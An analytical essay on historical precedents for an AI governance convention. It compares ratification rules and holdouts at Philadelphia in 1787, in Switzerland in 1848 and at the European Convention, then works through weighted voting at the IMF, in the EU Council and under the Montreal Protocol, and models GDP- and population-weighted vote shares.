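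*For: Connecticut 5 + New Jersey 4 + Delaware 1 + Maryland 6 + North Carolina 5 = 21. Against: Virginia 10 + Pennsylvania 8 + South Carolina 5 + Georgia 3 = 26.*

With Massachusetts still divided, the compromise would have failed. The large states might then have written a constitution that suited them better, but nine states would still have had to ratify it. Delaware, which gained two senators alongside its one representative, was the first state to ratify the actual Constitution. A weighted vote makes it easier for large states to win at a convention, but it can also produce a text that small states have less reason to accept.

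### Nine states out of thirteen

Delegates settled the ratification rule at the end of August. *The Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*, Madison's notes, records that on 30 August James Wilson of Pennsylvania suggested requiring seven states, a bare majority. Wilson compared the country to a house on fire, which people must put out without worrying about ordinary rules. Daniel Carroll of Maryland wanted all thirteen, because the states had founded the confederation unanimously and only unanimity could dissolve it. Gouverneur Morris thought fewer states should be required if they bordered one another than if they were scattered.

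James Madison of Virginia proposed a weighted threshold the next day. According to his notes for *Friday, August 31*, any seven or more states could have brought the Constitution into force if they were together entitled to at least 33 of the 65 seats in the first House. This would have required a majority of the people as well as of the states. The delegates instead chose a fixed number of states. Only Maryland supported requiring all thirteen, and a proposal for ten lost by seven states to four. The delegates approved nine by eight states to three, after George Mason of Virginia pointed out that the old Congress already needed nine states for its most important decisions.

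Nine states turned out to meet Madison's test anyway. Even the nine with the fewest seats had a majority of the House between them:

*1 + 1 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 6 = 33 of 65 seats.*

The Coalition's rule that 65% of participating states must ratify has no such safeguard, because countries differ in size far more than the American states did. Madison's double test would provide one by letting a charter enter into force only after ratification by a certain number of states that together had a certain share of the participants' population or GDP.

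The delegates also voted, nine states to one, to limit the Constitution to the states that ratified it. Article VII combined both decisions by providing that ratification by nine state conventions would establish the Constitution "between the States ratifying the same". A single state could therefore no longer block the Constitution from taking effect, but it would be bound only if it ratified.

Voters in most states elected special conventions to decide whether to ratify the U.S. Constitution. Guerreschi, in *Lessons of the U.S. Constitutional Convention for a democratic governance of AI*, mistakenly writes that nine state legislatures had to approve it. The delegates in Philadelphia had deliberately chosen conventions over legislatures. Madison argued that the legislatures would be less willing to approve the Constitution because it took powers away from the state governments, and that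 they might obstruct ratification through procedures that seemed to promote it. Luther Martin of Maryland wanted to leave the decision to the legislatures, and warned of unrest if the government and the people took different sides.

The Americans therefore bypassed the bodies that had blocked the import tax. This would be much harder for an AI convention. A country can hold a referendum on a treaty or elect a special assembly to consider it, but under international law its government still has to express its consent. The government also decides whether to hold the referendum or elect the assembly, and it stands to lose power under the treaty.

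### Madison's defence

Madison defended the new rule, which let nine states put the plan into effect, in two newspaper essays of January 1788, when several states had yet to vote. In *The Federalist 40*, he conceded that the delegates had "departed from the tenor of their commission" by adopting it. But he called it absurd to leave the fate of twelve states to a thirteenth, and cited Rhode Island, which held one-sixtieth of the American people and whose majority had defeated a measure that the other fifty-nine sixtieths wanted. He added that the convention had only given advice, and that its text would be worth no more than the paper it was written on unless the people approved it.

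This second argument is better, and it would apply equally well to an AI convention. Delegates who draft a text without full authority take nothing from anyone, as long as each state can still reject the text.

In *The Federalist 43*, Madison asked how some of the states could replace the Articles of Confederation, a solemn compact, without the consent of all. His first answer was necessity and self-preservation. His second came from the law of treaties, under which a breach by one party released the others. He thought the Articles had no higher standing than a treaty because in most states only the legislature had approved them. All the states had broken the Articles in some way, for example by failing to pay their share.

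Madison overstated his case when he held that breaking any one article broke the whole treaty, whereas modern law requires a serious breach. An AI convention would not normally need this argument, because its charter would not have to replace any existing treaty on AI. It would need a similar argument only to change the UN Charter against the wishes of a permanent member.

Madison also asked how the nine or more states would treat the rest. He said only that the two groups would have no political relation but would still owe each other justice, and he hoped the question would never arise.

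### New York and Rhode Island

New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, and Virginia followed a few days later. Opponents of the Constitution had a large majority in New York's ratifying convention, and at first they wanted to accept it only on conditions. On 23 July the convention dropped the conditions by 40 votes to 19 and settled for stating its confidence that the new Congress would consider amendments. Three days later New York ratified by 30 votes to 27, according to Concordia University Irvine's account of the debates.

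New York is the strongest American evidence for the Coalition's method. In 1786 New York alone blocked the import tax, and every other state had to wait. In 1788 the new government would start with or without New York, so its delegates could decide only whether to join. New York joined because it now had more to lose by staying out, not because a majority had outvoted it in Philadelphia, where it had no vote by the end of the convention.

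Rhode Island took almost two years longer. Its legislature refused to call a convention and instead held a referendum in March 1788, in which voters rejected the Constitution by 2,714 to 238. The Constitution's supporters in the two main ports boycotted the referendum, so by one count Providence, which had about 500 voters, recorded one vote against and none in favour.

By then the other states were losing patience. The new Congress met in March 1789, and North Carolina's ratification that November left Rhode Island alone outside the union. Congress had decided to treat Rhode Island's trade as foreign from 15 January 1790 unless the state called a convention. Two days after the deadline, the state's upper house split evenly on whether to call one, and Governor John Collins cast the deciding vote in favour. His party then dropped him. The convention met in March and adjourned without a decision.

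On 18 May the US Senate passed a bill to ban all trade between Rhode Island and the other states, by land and sea. Offenders would forfeit their goods, pay $500 and spend up to six months in prison. The bill also demanded $25,000 as Rhode Island's share of old expenses. The editors' notes to *John Adams to William Ellery, 19 May 1790* record that Senator William Maclay, who opposed the bill, compared it to a robber's use of a dagger. In the letter Adams, then vice president, suggested that if the inland towns still refused the Constitution, the seaports should adopt it themselves and ask Congress for protection. Providence instructed its delegates along the same lines.

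Rhode Island ratified on 29 May by 34 votes to 32, before the House of Representatives had passed the trade bill. The threat of the bill had worked without its passage, but it was not the only cause. The Country party had finished paying off the state debt by September 1789, so it had less to lose from joining, and its leaders were already looking for a way to ratify without appearing to change sides. Because the margin was two votes, either the threat or the repayment of the debt could have decided the result.

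### Switzerland in 1848

Switzerland's 22 cantons had been allies since 1815 under a Federal Pact. Their envoys met in a Diet where each canton had one vote, and each half of a divided canton had half a vote. In 1845 seven Catholic and conservative cantons formed a defensive league, the Sonderbund, and looked for support from Austria and France. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Auf dem Weg zum Bundesstaat* explains that the liberal cantons considered this a breach of the Pact, which prohibited alliances harmful to the confederation.

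The liberals gained a majority of twelve cantons in the Diet in the summer of 1847. They ordered the Sonderbund to disband and decided to revise the Pact. A short civil war followed in November and killed about 100 people. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs, the federal commander, Guillaume-Henri Dufour, avoided excesses and wanted to win before foreign powers could intervene.

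A commission of the Diet then wrote the constitution, so the Swiss did not hold a separate convention. The commission worked from 17 February to 8 April 1848, and the Diet debated its draft from May. Thirteen cantons approved the text on 27 June, according to the University of Zurich's *Entstehung des schweizerischen Bundesstaates* (2024). The cantons then held their own votes in August and September, most by ballot or in open-air assemblies of citizens.

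The constitution's transitional articles required each canton to vote as its own constitution prescribed and left the Diet to decide whether the new constitution had passed. They did not specify how many cantons had to approve it. Under the 1815 Pact, all of them would have had to agree. According to Swissvotes, a University of Bern database of Swiss referendums, the liberal majority relied on the vague formula of a "sufficient majority", which gave the Diet full discretion.

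According to Swissinfo, 15½ cantons supported the constitution and 6½ opposed it. That put 70% of the cantons in favour, close to the American threshold of 69%.

On 12 September the Diet declared that the constitution had passed. Accounts of its final vote differ on whether only 16 cantons approved this decision or the envoys of several Catholic cantons abstained. The Americans had fixed their threshold before any state voted, whereas the Swiss majority decided whether the result was sufficient after seeing it. An AI convention that left its threshold open would give every reluctant government a reason to reject the outcome.

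Switzerland also went further than Article VII in how it treated the losing side. The first article of the Swiss Confederation's *Bundesverfassung der Schweizerischen Eidgenossenschaft* lists all 22 cantons as members, including those that had voted no. The Swiss Federal Archives' *The Swiss state and its citizens after 1848* states that the victors regarded the constitution as binding on every canton, and that the defeated Catholic cantons at first tried to resist. They could do little about it. The Swiss case shows that a majority can end the minority's veto over entry into force and bind the minority too, but this majority had used its army to defeat the minority in a war ten months earlier.

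### The European Convention and the constitutional treaty

The European Union held its own convention without any threat of war. From 28 February 2002 to 10 July 2003, representatives of governments, national parliaments and EU institutions met in Brussels under Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former French president. Delegates from the countries about to join also took part. COMECE's *Reports on the plenary sessions of the European Convention* (2003), which Catholic and Protestant church bodies compiled, counts 52 days of plenary sessions and more than 1,800 speeches.

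The convention adopted its draft by consensus, in two parts, on 13 June and 10 July 2003. It took no formal votes on the text, weighted or otherwise. Much depended on the judgement of its chairman, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, about what everyone could accept. According to CVCE, a research centre on European integration, Giscard kept in touch with the governments and steered the discussion towards what they would accept. On 13 June he told journalists that the draft had received an almost unanimous welcome. Agence Europe's *Chairman Valéry Giscard d'Estaing says the text he will submit in Thessalonika* (2003) adds that he urged the heads of government to stay close to it.

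Governments began negotiating the final treaty in October 2003, and CVCE's *The Constitutional Treaty of 29 October 2004* reports that they made only a small number of amendments to the convention's draft. But each government still had a veto over the text. The talks broke down that December, mainly because Spain and Poland objected to new voting rules for the EU's Council. The governments reached agreement in June 2004 and signed the treaty in October.

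The convention therefore achieved most of what the Coalition hopes for at the drafting stage. Delegates, not all of them diplomats, worked on a single text for sixteen months, and national governments found it hard to dismantle afterwards. But EUobserver's *Ratification problems loom over Convention* had warned, while the draft was still under discussion, that all 25 members of the enlarged Union would have to ratify it. The draft provided only that the heads of government would discuss the matter if some members had not ratified within two years.

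French voters rejected the treaty on 29 May 2005 with about 55% against, and Dutch voters rejected it on 1 June with nearly 62%. Spain had already approved it in a referendum, and other countries had ratified it in their parliaments, but it could not take effect unless every member ratified it. The governments later moved most of its reforms into the Treaty of Lisbon, which also needed every member's ratification. Irish voters rejected that treaty in 2008 and approved it in a second referendum the next year.

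A European version of Article VII would have let the willing members go ahead, but it would also have raised the question that Madison avoided, on a much larger scale. Rhode Island had a sixtieth of the American population, while France had about 13% of the Union's population and was one of its founders. The other members would have had to either run the new Union beside the old one, in which France kept all its rights, or ask France to leave. Governments that had spent fifty years building a common market with France had little wish to do either.

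### What separated the successes from the failure

| | America, 1787–1790 | Switzerland, 1848 | Europe, 2002–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting vote | Majority of states, one vote each | Majority of cantons, one vote each | Consensus, then agreement of every government |
| Ratification rule | Nine state conventions of thirteen | A "sufficient majority", which the Diet judged afterwards | All 25 members |
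| Treatment of holdouts | Not bound, but isolated and threatened with a trade ban | Bound despite voting no | Each could stop the treaty for everyone |
| What already joined the members | A shared Congress, war debts and a league for defence | The 1815 Pact, and the liberals' victory in the civil war | EU treaties, institutions and a common market |
| Result | All thirteen ratified | In force in all 22 cantons | Abandoned |

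None of the three drafting bodies weighted its votes by population or wealth. The Coalition can claim them as precedents for a convention, or for replacing unanimity, but not for its voting formula. Madison's motion of 31 August came closest to that formula, but it concerned ratification rather than voting in the convention.

The drafting vote also explains little of the difference in results. Nearly all the members of Europe's convention welcomed its text, while several delegates at Philadelphia went home early or refused to sign. The European treaty failed because of its ratification rule. The cases therefore support the Coalition's view that a veto over entry into force can block a text that most members want, and that lowering the threshold can allow it to take effect.

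Lowering the ratification threshold worked in America and Switzerland because the majority could manage without the holdouts or make them comply. Congress could govern the other twelve states while Rhode Island stayed out, and the Swiss liberals had already defeated their opponents in battle. In Europe, nobody seriously tried to lower the threshold when France was the holdout.

### Would it work between rival nuclear powers?

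Congress could threaten Rhode Island in 1790 because it was small, its neighbours surrounded it, and its own merchants wanted to join the Union. None of this is true of the United States or China. Fifty smaller countries could threaten to stop trading with either one, but they would hurt themselves badly and invite retaliation. They could not defeat a nuclear power in war, as the Swiss majority defeated the dissenting cantons. Nor could they safely ignore it, because a superpower outside an AI treaty could keep building the systems the treaty was meant to prevent.

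The American states also had far more in common than today's rivals do. A supporter of the Constitution told New York's ratifying convention that heaven had given Americans a means of union it had "withheld from other nations". According to Concordia University Irvine, they spoke the same language, professed the same religion and agreed that all power came from the people. Madison wrote in *The Federalist 43* that governments with different principles were less suited to any kind of federation. He quoted Montesquieu's remark that Greece was lost once the king of Macedon gained a seat in its league, and thought that Macedon's superior strength had contributed to the loss. Admitting either of today's superpowers to a league would raise the same worry.

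The Coalition's best answer is that need, more than affection, united the American states. Guerreschi argues in his essay on 1787 that the states found the Articles inadequate for both their economy and their security, and that AI gives all countries the same two reasons to act. The historical record partly supports him. The states quarrelled over debts, trade and paper money, and some newspapers called for dividing Rhode Island among its neighbours. Yet five states started the process at Annapolis without waiting for the rest. Less than four years later, all thirteen had ratified the Constitution, including the two that had blocked the import tax.

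Shared danger did not bring the United States and the Soviet Union together in 1946. Both governments understood what atomic bombs could do, and each concluded that it needed its own. Fear can bring states together when they mainly fear the same thing, as the American states feared bankruptcy and foreign powers, but it drives them apart when they fear each other most.

The Coalition could reply that a convention can begin without the United States and China. Once a charter is in force among many other countries, the two superpowers would face the choice New York faced in 1788, whether to join or stay outside. New York joined because staying outside would have harmed it. For staying outside to harm the United States or China, the members would have to control something that both need. Some smaller countries do, since Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese companies supply machines and chips that the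 leading AI developers depend on. But the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan also rely on the United States for their defence, so using those supplies to pressure Washington would be a large risk.

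## Weighted voting in the IMF, the EU Council and the Montreal Protocol

None of the three conventions weighted its votes, but governments have accepted weighted voting in other organisations for about a century. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) gives more votes to larger economies. Voting in the Council of the European Union takes account of population as well as the number of states. Under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, voting at first took account of each state's use of the harmful chemicals. Under all three systems, a majority can take important decisions over a member's objection.

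### From unanimity to majorities and weights

The earliest international organisations decided everything unanimously, because governments thought that a decision imposed on a state would violate its sovereignty. Technical unions began to use majority votes in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal research note that relies partly on conversations with language models. The unions had narrow tasks, and their delegates were often technical experts, who accepted being outvoted more readily than diplomats did.

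Majority voting spread after the First World War, although the League of Nations kept unanimity for most matters. Organisations that managed trade in a single commodity began to weight votes by exports and imports, which were easy to measure. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference gave the IMF and the World Bank weighted voting. Most other UN bodies adopted majority voting with one vote per state. Powerful states expected to be outvoted in the General Assembly, so they made sure its resolutions would not bind them.

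Developing countries began campaigning against weighted voting in the 1960s, though some still supported it in development banks and commodity agreements. Of 266 organisations from the decades after 1945, about 45% used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted voting. These figures are approximate because many organisations use different rules for different decisions.

States readily join an organisation that requires unanimity, but it struggles to decide anything. Majority voting allows quicker decisions, but states that expect to be outvoted may refuse to join. Weighted voting helps to attract powerful states but leaves weaker ones more exposed to being outvoted.

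The satellite organisation Intelsat, founded in 1964, shows how a leading power might accept such a bargain. According to Forethought, the United States could have built a communications satellite system alone, but it gave up some control to get the political credit for an international one. Votes depended on each country's share of long-distance telephone traffic, and the first agreements guaranteed the United States at least 50.5% of the votes. If members could not agree unanimously on an important matter, the United States needed the support of other members holding 12.5% of the votes, which meant winning over some Europeans. After 60 days, 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%.

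The United States joined Intelsat with a veto and more than half the votes, and accepted a smaller share nine years later. Under the Coalition's plan for a shared AI lab, it would join with far less voting power.

### Quotas and votes in the IMF

The IMF lends to countries in economic distress. Each of its 191 members has a quota, which sets the most it must contribute, largely determines its votes and affects how much it can borrow. A government that wants more votes therefore has to accept a larger financial commitment.

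The IMF uses a formula to judge what each country's quota should be. It has four variables, each measured as the country's share of the world total:

*Calculated quota share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95*

The IMF measures GDP as a blend, weighted 60% at market exchange rates and 40% at purchasing-power rates. The Coalition has not settled how to measure GDP. Openness is the sum of a country's current payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, since a country with unstable income is more likely to need a loan. Reserves are a country's holdings of foreign currency and gold.

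The exponent, 0.95, slightly narrows the gap between large and small countries. If one country's weighted average is 200 times another's, its calculated share is only about 153 times as large. The IMF then scales the shares so they add up to 100%.

Every member also receives the same number of basic votes. Under an older rule, which vLex's *What are quotas?* reproduces, each had 250 basic votes plus one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (SDRs, the IMF's unit of account) in its quota. Basic votes therefore made up a smaller share of the total each time the members raised quotas. They are now about 5% of all votes. In 2024 they made up more than half of Andorra's 2,284 votes, but less than 0.2% of the United States' 831,401.

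Small countries rarely cast their votes alone on the IMF's Executive Board. The members with the five largest quotas each appoint a director, while most others form groups that each elect one. In April 2017, the same director represented Belgium, with 65,571 votes, and Montenegro, with 2,069, according to the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2017). The Board seeks consensus and seldom takes a formal vote.

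### How 16.49% becomes a veto

The United States has 16.49% of the votes in the IMF, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing. How much influence this gives it depends on the share of votes a decision needs to pass.

| IMF decision | Threshold | Can the United States block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Most daily business, such as approving a loan programme | 50% | No |
| Investment decisions | 70% | No |
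| Changes to quotas and amendments to the founding treaty | 85% | Yes |

At 85%, the other members cannot reach the threshold without the United States:

*All members except the United States: 100 − 16.49 = 83.51%, which is less than 85%.*

No other country can do this alone. Japan had 6.14% of the votes in 2024 and China 6.08%, so even together they could not block a decision. *金磚國家呼籲改革國際貨幣基金組織和世界銀行* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, overstates the case in saying that the American share is enough to veto any IMF decision. The United States can block a change to its own voting share, but other members can outvote it on an ordinary loan.

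An amendment to the founding treaty also needs the acceptance of three-fifths of the members, so 77 small countries could block one regardless of their combined share of the votes. Small states must act together to use this protection, whereas the 85% threshold lets one large state block an amendment alone.

### China's growth and its share of the votes

China produces roughly a sixth of the world's output at market prices but has about a sixteenth of the IMF's votes. Japan has slightly more votes than China, though its economy is less than a quarter of the size. China's share of the votes was 6.09% in April 2017 and almost the same in 2024, according to a later IMF table, although China's economy had grown by more than a third.

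The last reform to move votes towards China and other emerging economies dates from December 2010. A key part of it was an amendment that needed acceptance by 113 members with 85% of the votes. In April 2015, when Congress had still not approved the package, the Congressional Research Service (2015) explained that the amendment could not pass without the United States, which then had 16.75% of the votes. Congress approved the package that December, and the amendment took effect in January 2016. By then 149 members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted it, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement*. Without the American votes, the total would have been about 77%.

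In December 2023 the members agreed on another increase in quotas, which left each country's share of the votes unchanged. Lawder and Shalal reported for Reuters in April 2026 that Congress had not approved even this increase, despite support from the current and previous Treasury secretaries. A proposed amendment to a defence bill, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would have allowed the United States to raise its quota by half, or about SDR 41.5 billion.

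In September 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors from the BRICS group, which includes China, India, Brazil and Russia, called for the governance of the IMF and the World Bank to reflect changes in the world economy. But any change in IMF quotas needs American consent, and the IMF cannot change a member's quota unless that member agrees.

The Coalition wants GDP to count for less and less in its votes. If members had to approve each reduction, the states that stood to lose votes might block it, as the United States can at the IMF. To avoid this, the Coalition would need to write the whole schedule of reductions into the charter from the start.

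China has also gained influence by leading the effort to found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which weights votes by contributions. The United States is not a member. Britain joined with about 3% of the votes and the Netherlands with about 1%, so wealthy countries will accept a small share when the organisation and its costs are limited. A superpower that disliked its weight in an AI organisation could likewise set up its own.

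### The double majority in the EU Council

Ministers from the 27 member governments meet in the Council of the European Union, which adopts most EU laws together with the European Parliament. From 1957, larger states had more votes than smaller ones. Since November 2014, the Council has counted states and people separately. *New method of calculating a qualified majority*, a note from Germany's statistics office, Destatis, links this change to the principle of "one citizen - one vote".

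A proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive, now needs the support of at least 55% of the states (15 of the 27), and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council adopts about 80% of EU legislation under this rule, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. If the proposal comes from neither the Commission nor the EU's foreign policy chief, 72% of the states (20 of the 27) must support it. An abstention counts as a vote against.

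The population test alone would give the largest states too much power, so at least four states must oppose a law to block it on population grounds. Suppose that Germany, France and Italy, which have about 47% of the EU's people, vote against a law that the other 24 support:

*States in favour: 24 of 27 = 89%, above 55%. Population in favour: 100 − 47 = 53%, below 65%. States against: 3, fewer than the 4 needed to block.*

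The law passes even though it misses the population threshold by 12 percentage points. If Malta, which has about 0.1% of the population, joined the three or abstained, the law would fail.

Small states can also block a law if enough of them oppose it. Any 13 states can do this, because at most 14 are then left in favour, one fewer than the rule requires. The 13 smallest have only about a tenth of the EU's people. Large and small states therefore need each other's votes to pass laws, and no single government can block a law under this rule.

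The change did not suit Poland, which had resisted a similar rule in 2003. *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*, an article by the environmental campaign group Transport & Environment, calculates that in 2014 Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia went from together having 63% of what they needed to block a law (58 of 92 votes) to having 36% (64 million of 179 million people).

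Poland obtained two concessions. The first allowed any government to ask the Council to use the old rules for a particular vote until 31 March 2017, as Poptcheva and Devaney (2014) of the European Parliament's research service noted. The second lets a group of states that falls somewhat short of a blocking minority ask the Council to keep looking for a compromise. States with 55% of the population needed to block, or about 19% of the EU's total, can now do this. Their request can delay a law, but a simple majority can end the delay.

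### What EU governments still decide unanimously

Governments kept their vetoes over the matters they considered most sensitive. The Council of the European Union's *Unanimity* lists:

- most foreign and security policy;
- the admission of new members;
- new rights for EU citizens;
- the harmonisation of indirect taxes;
- the EU's revenue and long-term budget;
- some matters of justice and policing, such as family law and joint police operations;
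- the harmonisation of national laws on social security.

The Council also needs unanimity to amend a Commission proposal without the Commission's agreement. An abstention does not block a unanimous decision, so a government can let a measure it dislikes pass without voting for it.

Governments shortened the list of subjects that require unanimity in the Single European Act of 1986 and again in the Treaty of Lisbon, which extended majority voting to 44 more treaty articles, according to the Fondation Robert Schuman's *List of the Articles Coming under Qualified Majority Voting* (2007). Every member had to ratify these treaties, so each government had to consent before it lost a veto. EUR-Lex's *Unanimity* explains that special clauses also allow governments to move a subject to majority voting without a new treaty, but only if they all agree.

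### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer (1987) limits how much of each listed chemical its parties may produce and consume. The listed chemicals include the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its drafters expected the science to change, so they included a quick way to tighten the limits.

Expert panels assess the evidence at least every four years. The parties may then decide on an "adjustment", which changes how much of a listed substance they must give up and by when. The secretariat sends out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties must try to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. A two-thirds majority of those voting is then enough if it also passes a second test. The decision doesn't need to be ratified by any parliament.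 It binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

Under the original second test, the states in the majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. This weighted states by the activity the treaty regulated and favoured industrial countries, which used most of the chemicals. The treaty gave special terms only to developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year.

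In June 1990 the parties agreed to replace that test. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* requires a majority of the developing countries that qualify for special terms and a majority of all the other parties. Suppose that 180 parties vote, of which 135 are in the developing group:

*Two-thirds of 180 = 120. The 135 developing countries could reach this number alone, but they also need at least 23 of the other 45.*

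Each group can block an adjustment, but no single state can. The United States lost the extra weight it had from its large consumption, and its vote now counts the same as any other in its group.

Besides giving developing countries votes, the amendment let them delay the new controls by ten years and created a Multilateral Fund, financed by the richer parties, to pay their agreed extra costs of compliance. It also tied their obligations to that help. If a developing country could not comply because the money or technology had not arrived, it could notify the secretariat, and the parties would suspend the usual procedure against it while they considered the case.

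The parties needed these countries to join because growth in their use of the chemicals could undo the cuts made elsewhere. Weights based on past consumption would have given these countries little say over a treaty that would restrict their future industries, so the parties changed the voting rules to attract them.

### Why new chemicals still need ratification

An adjustment can change controls only on chemicals the treaty already lists. To add another chemical, the parties must use the amendment procedure in the parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt an amendment to the protocol (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Amendment of the Convention or protocols*). The amendment enters into force once two-thirds of the parties have ratified it, and it binds only parties that have ratified it.

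The two procedures differ because of what a state consents to when it ratifies the protocol. It accepts that CFCs are harmful, that it must limit them and that the other parties may later change the limits. It has not agreed to limit a chemical its negotiators never discussed, which another of its industries may depend on. If the parties could add any substance by vote, a government joining the protocol could not know what it might later have to limit.

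The London meeting of June 1990 used both procedures. Its adjustments entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to a US government text in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). Its amendment, which added new chemicals, entered into force on 10 August 1992, and only for the states that had ratified it. In 1997, the parties noted that many of them had still not ratified that amendment or the 1992 Copenhagen amendment.

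The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings by 2018 at which the parties had agreed on adjustments. The current text required developed countries to stop producing and consuming the main CFCs by 1996, except for uses the parties agreed were essential, and developing countries to do so by 2010. The power to vote probably helped even when nobody used it, because a government that held out against a consensus knew the others could outvote it.

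The treaty also penalized states that stayed outside it. From January 1990 its parties had to ban imports of the original controlled substances from states that had not joined, and the London Amendment added a ban on exports to them from 1993. These sanctions restricted trade in the regulated goods, so the parties did not need a Security Council vote to impose them.

A party that cannot accept an adjustment can give notice of withdrawal at any time after four years under the first controls, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later. It cannot remain a party and reject only the adjustment, because the treaty allows no reservations.

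### Why states accepted these rules

States accepted these voting rules when they ratified the treaties, before other states could use the rules to outvote them. Likewise, all seven members of the fusion research project ITER, including the United States, China, Russia and the EU, had to approve its weighted voting system. According to Forethought, the EU has 45.6% of the votes and the other six have 9.1% each. Decisions on the budget, new members and amendments also require unanimity. So the United States and China will accept a body in which the EU has five times as many votes as either of them, provided they keep a veto over the budget and the rules.

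The Coalition proposes to use weighted votes earlier, to write the charter itself. States could still refuse to ratify the charter, but their delegates would not know what the organisation could do until the convention had voted. Governments at the IMF and in the EU Council, by contrast, know roughly what subjects a vote can cover.

A limited subject made it easier for states to accept being outvoted. The IMF deals mainly with money that its members have agreed to provide, and an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol affects only listed chemicals. EU law covers far more, so the EU is the best evidence that large states will accept majority votes on important matters. But its governments took decades to extend majority voting that far, one group of subjects at a time.

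The strongest members also kept control over whatever mattered most to them. The United States can block a change in its share of IMF votes. France and Germany can each block a common EU tax law or a decision on foreign policy. Under the Montreal Protocol, no state has a veto over adjustments, but each can refuse controls on a new chemical or withdraw from the treaty.

The Montreal Protocol suggests a more promising way for the Coalition to use a vote than writing a charter. States could first ratify a treaty that named certain dangerous AI activities and set initial limits on them. A qualified majority could then tighten those limits as the technology changed, without new ratifications. The United States and China would still have to join, but they would know in advance which activities a vote could affect. The Protocol's exit rule, which requires a year's notice, would be harder to copy.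 That rule is less risky for refrigerants than for AI, where a country could use the year to prepare to build what the treaty banned.

It is also uncertain how far these cases apply to security. Forethought suggests that weighted voting may be acceptable mainly in lending institutions, or where members contribute a lot of money. The Coalition's AI lab would meet the second condition, since members would have to pay for it. The Coalition's AI Safety Agency, which would enforce a ban on dangerous research inside member states, is more like a security organisation. The note cites a dataset of about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, in which security organisations were more likely than others to require unanimity.

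## What weighting by GDP and population would do to each state's vote

The Coalition wants votes to depend on GDP and population but has published no formula. The simplest one that fits its description requires a single choice, how much GDP should count compared with population. If *a* is the part of the vote that depends on GDP, a state's share of the votes is:

*Weight = a × (share of world GDP) + (1 − a) × (share of world population)*

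At a = 1 only GDP counts, and at a = 0 only population does. The Coalition plans to start somewhere between the two and let *a* fall to 0. If GDP and population count equally, the United States, with 25.5% of the world's output and 4.2% of its people, gets:

*0.5 × 25.5 + 0.5 × 4.2 = 14.9% of the votes*

### Each state's share

The GDP figures below are the IMF's forecasts for 2026. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports them as $32.6 trillion for the United States and $21.5 trillion for China at market exchange rates, together more than 42% of the world total. The population shares of individual countries come from Worldometer, a statistics website, and are consistent with the United Nations projections in INED's *Projections by countries*. The EU's members have about 450 million people in total. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, is the example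 of a very small state.

| Share of votes, % | Population only (a = 0) | Half and half, market GDP (a = 0.5) | Market GDP only (a = 1) | Half and half, purchasing-power GDP (a = 0.5) | Purchasing-power GDP only (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.2 | 14.9 | 25.5 | 9.4 | 14.6 |
| China | 17.0 | 16.9 | 16.8 | 18.4 | 19.9 |
| India | 17.8 | 10.5 | 3.2 | 13.2 | 8.6 |
| EU members together | 5.4 | 11.6 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
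| Japan | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Brazil | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Nigeria | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Nauru | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00015 | 0.00011 | 0.00007 |

At market prices, China's share of world output is almost the same as its share of world population, so it would have about 17% of the votes whatever the value of *a*. The United States would have six times as many votes if only GDP counted as it would if only population counted, while India would have far more if only population counted. A negotiation over *a* would therefore mainly set the United States, Europe and Japan against India and Africa, and China would have little at stake.

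### Who could block a decision

Opponents need more than 50% of the votes to block at a 50% threshold, more than 33.3% at a two-thirds threshold, and more than 15% at an 85% threshold. The next table uses market GDP and assumes that every state takes part.

| Threshold | Population only (a = 0) | Half and half (a = 0.5) | GDP only (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No state or pair | No state or pair | No state or pair |
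| Two-thirds | China with India | No state or pair | United States with China |
| 85% | China alone; India alone | China alone; the United States with one medium-sized ally | United States alone; China alone |
| Votes of the United States and China together | 21.2% | 31.8% | 42.3% |

The Coalition's claim that no single state could block the text is therefore true at a two-thirds threshold, whatever the balance between GDP and population, but false at 85%, because China would have a veto at every value of *a*. At market prices no state has more than 25.5% of the votes, so no state could block the text alone at any threshold up to about 74%.

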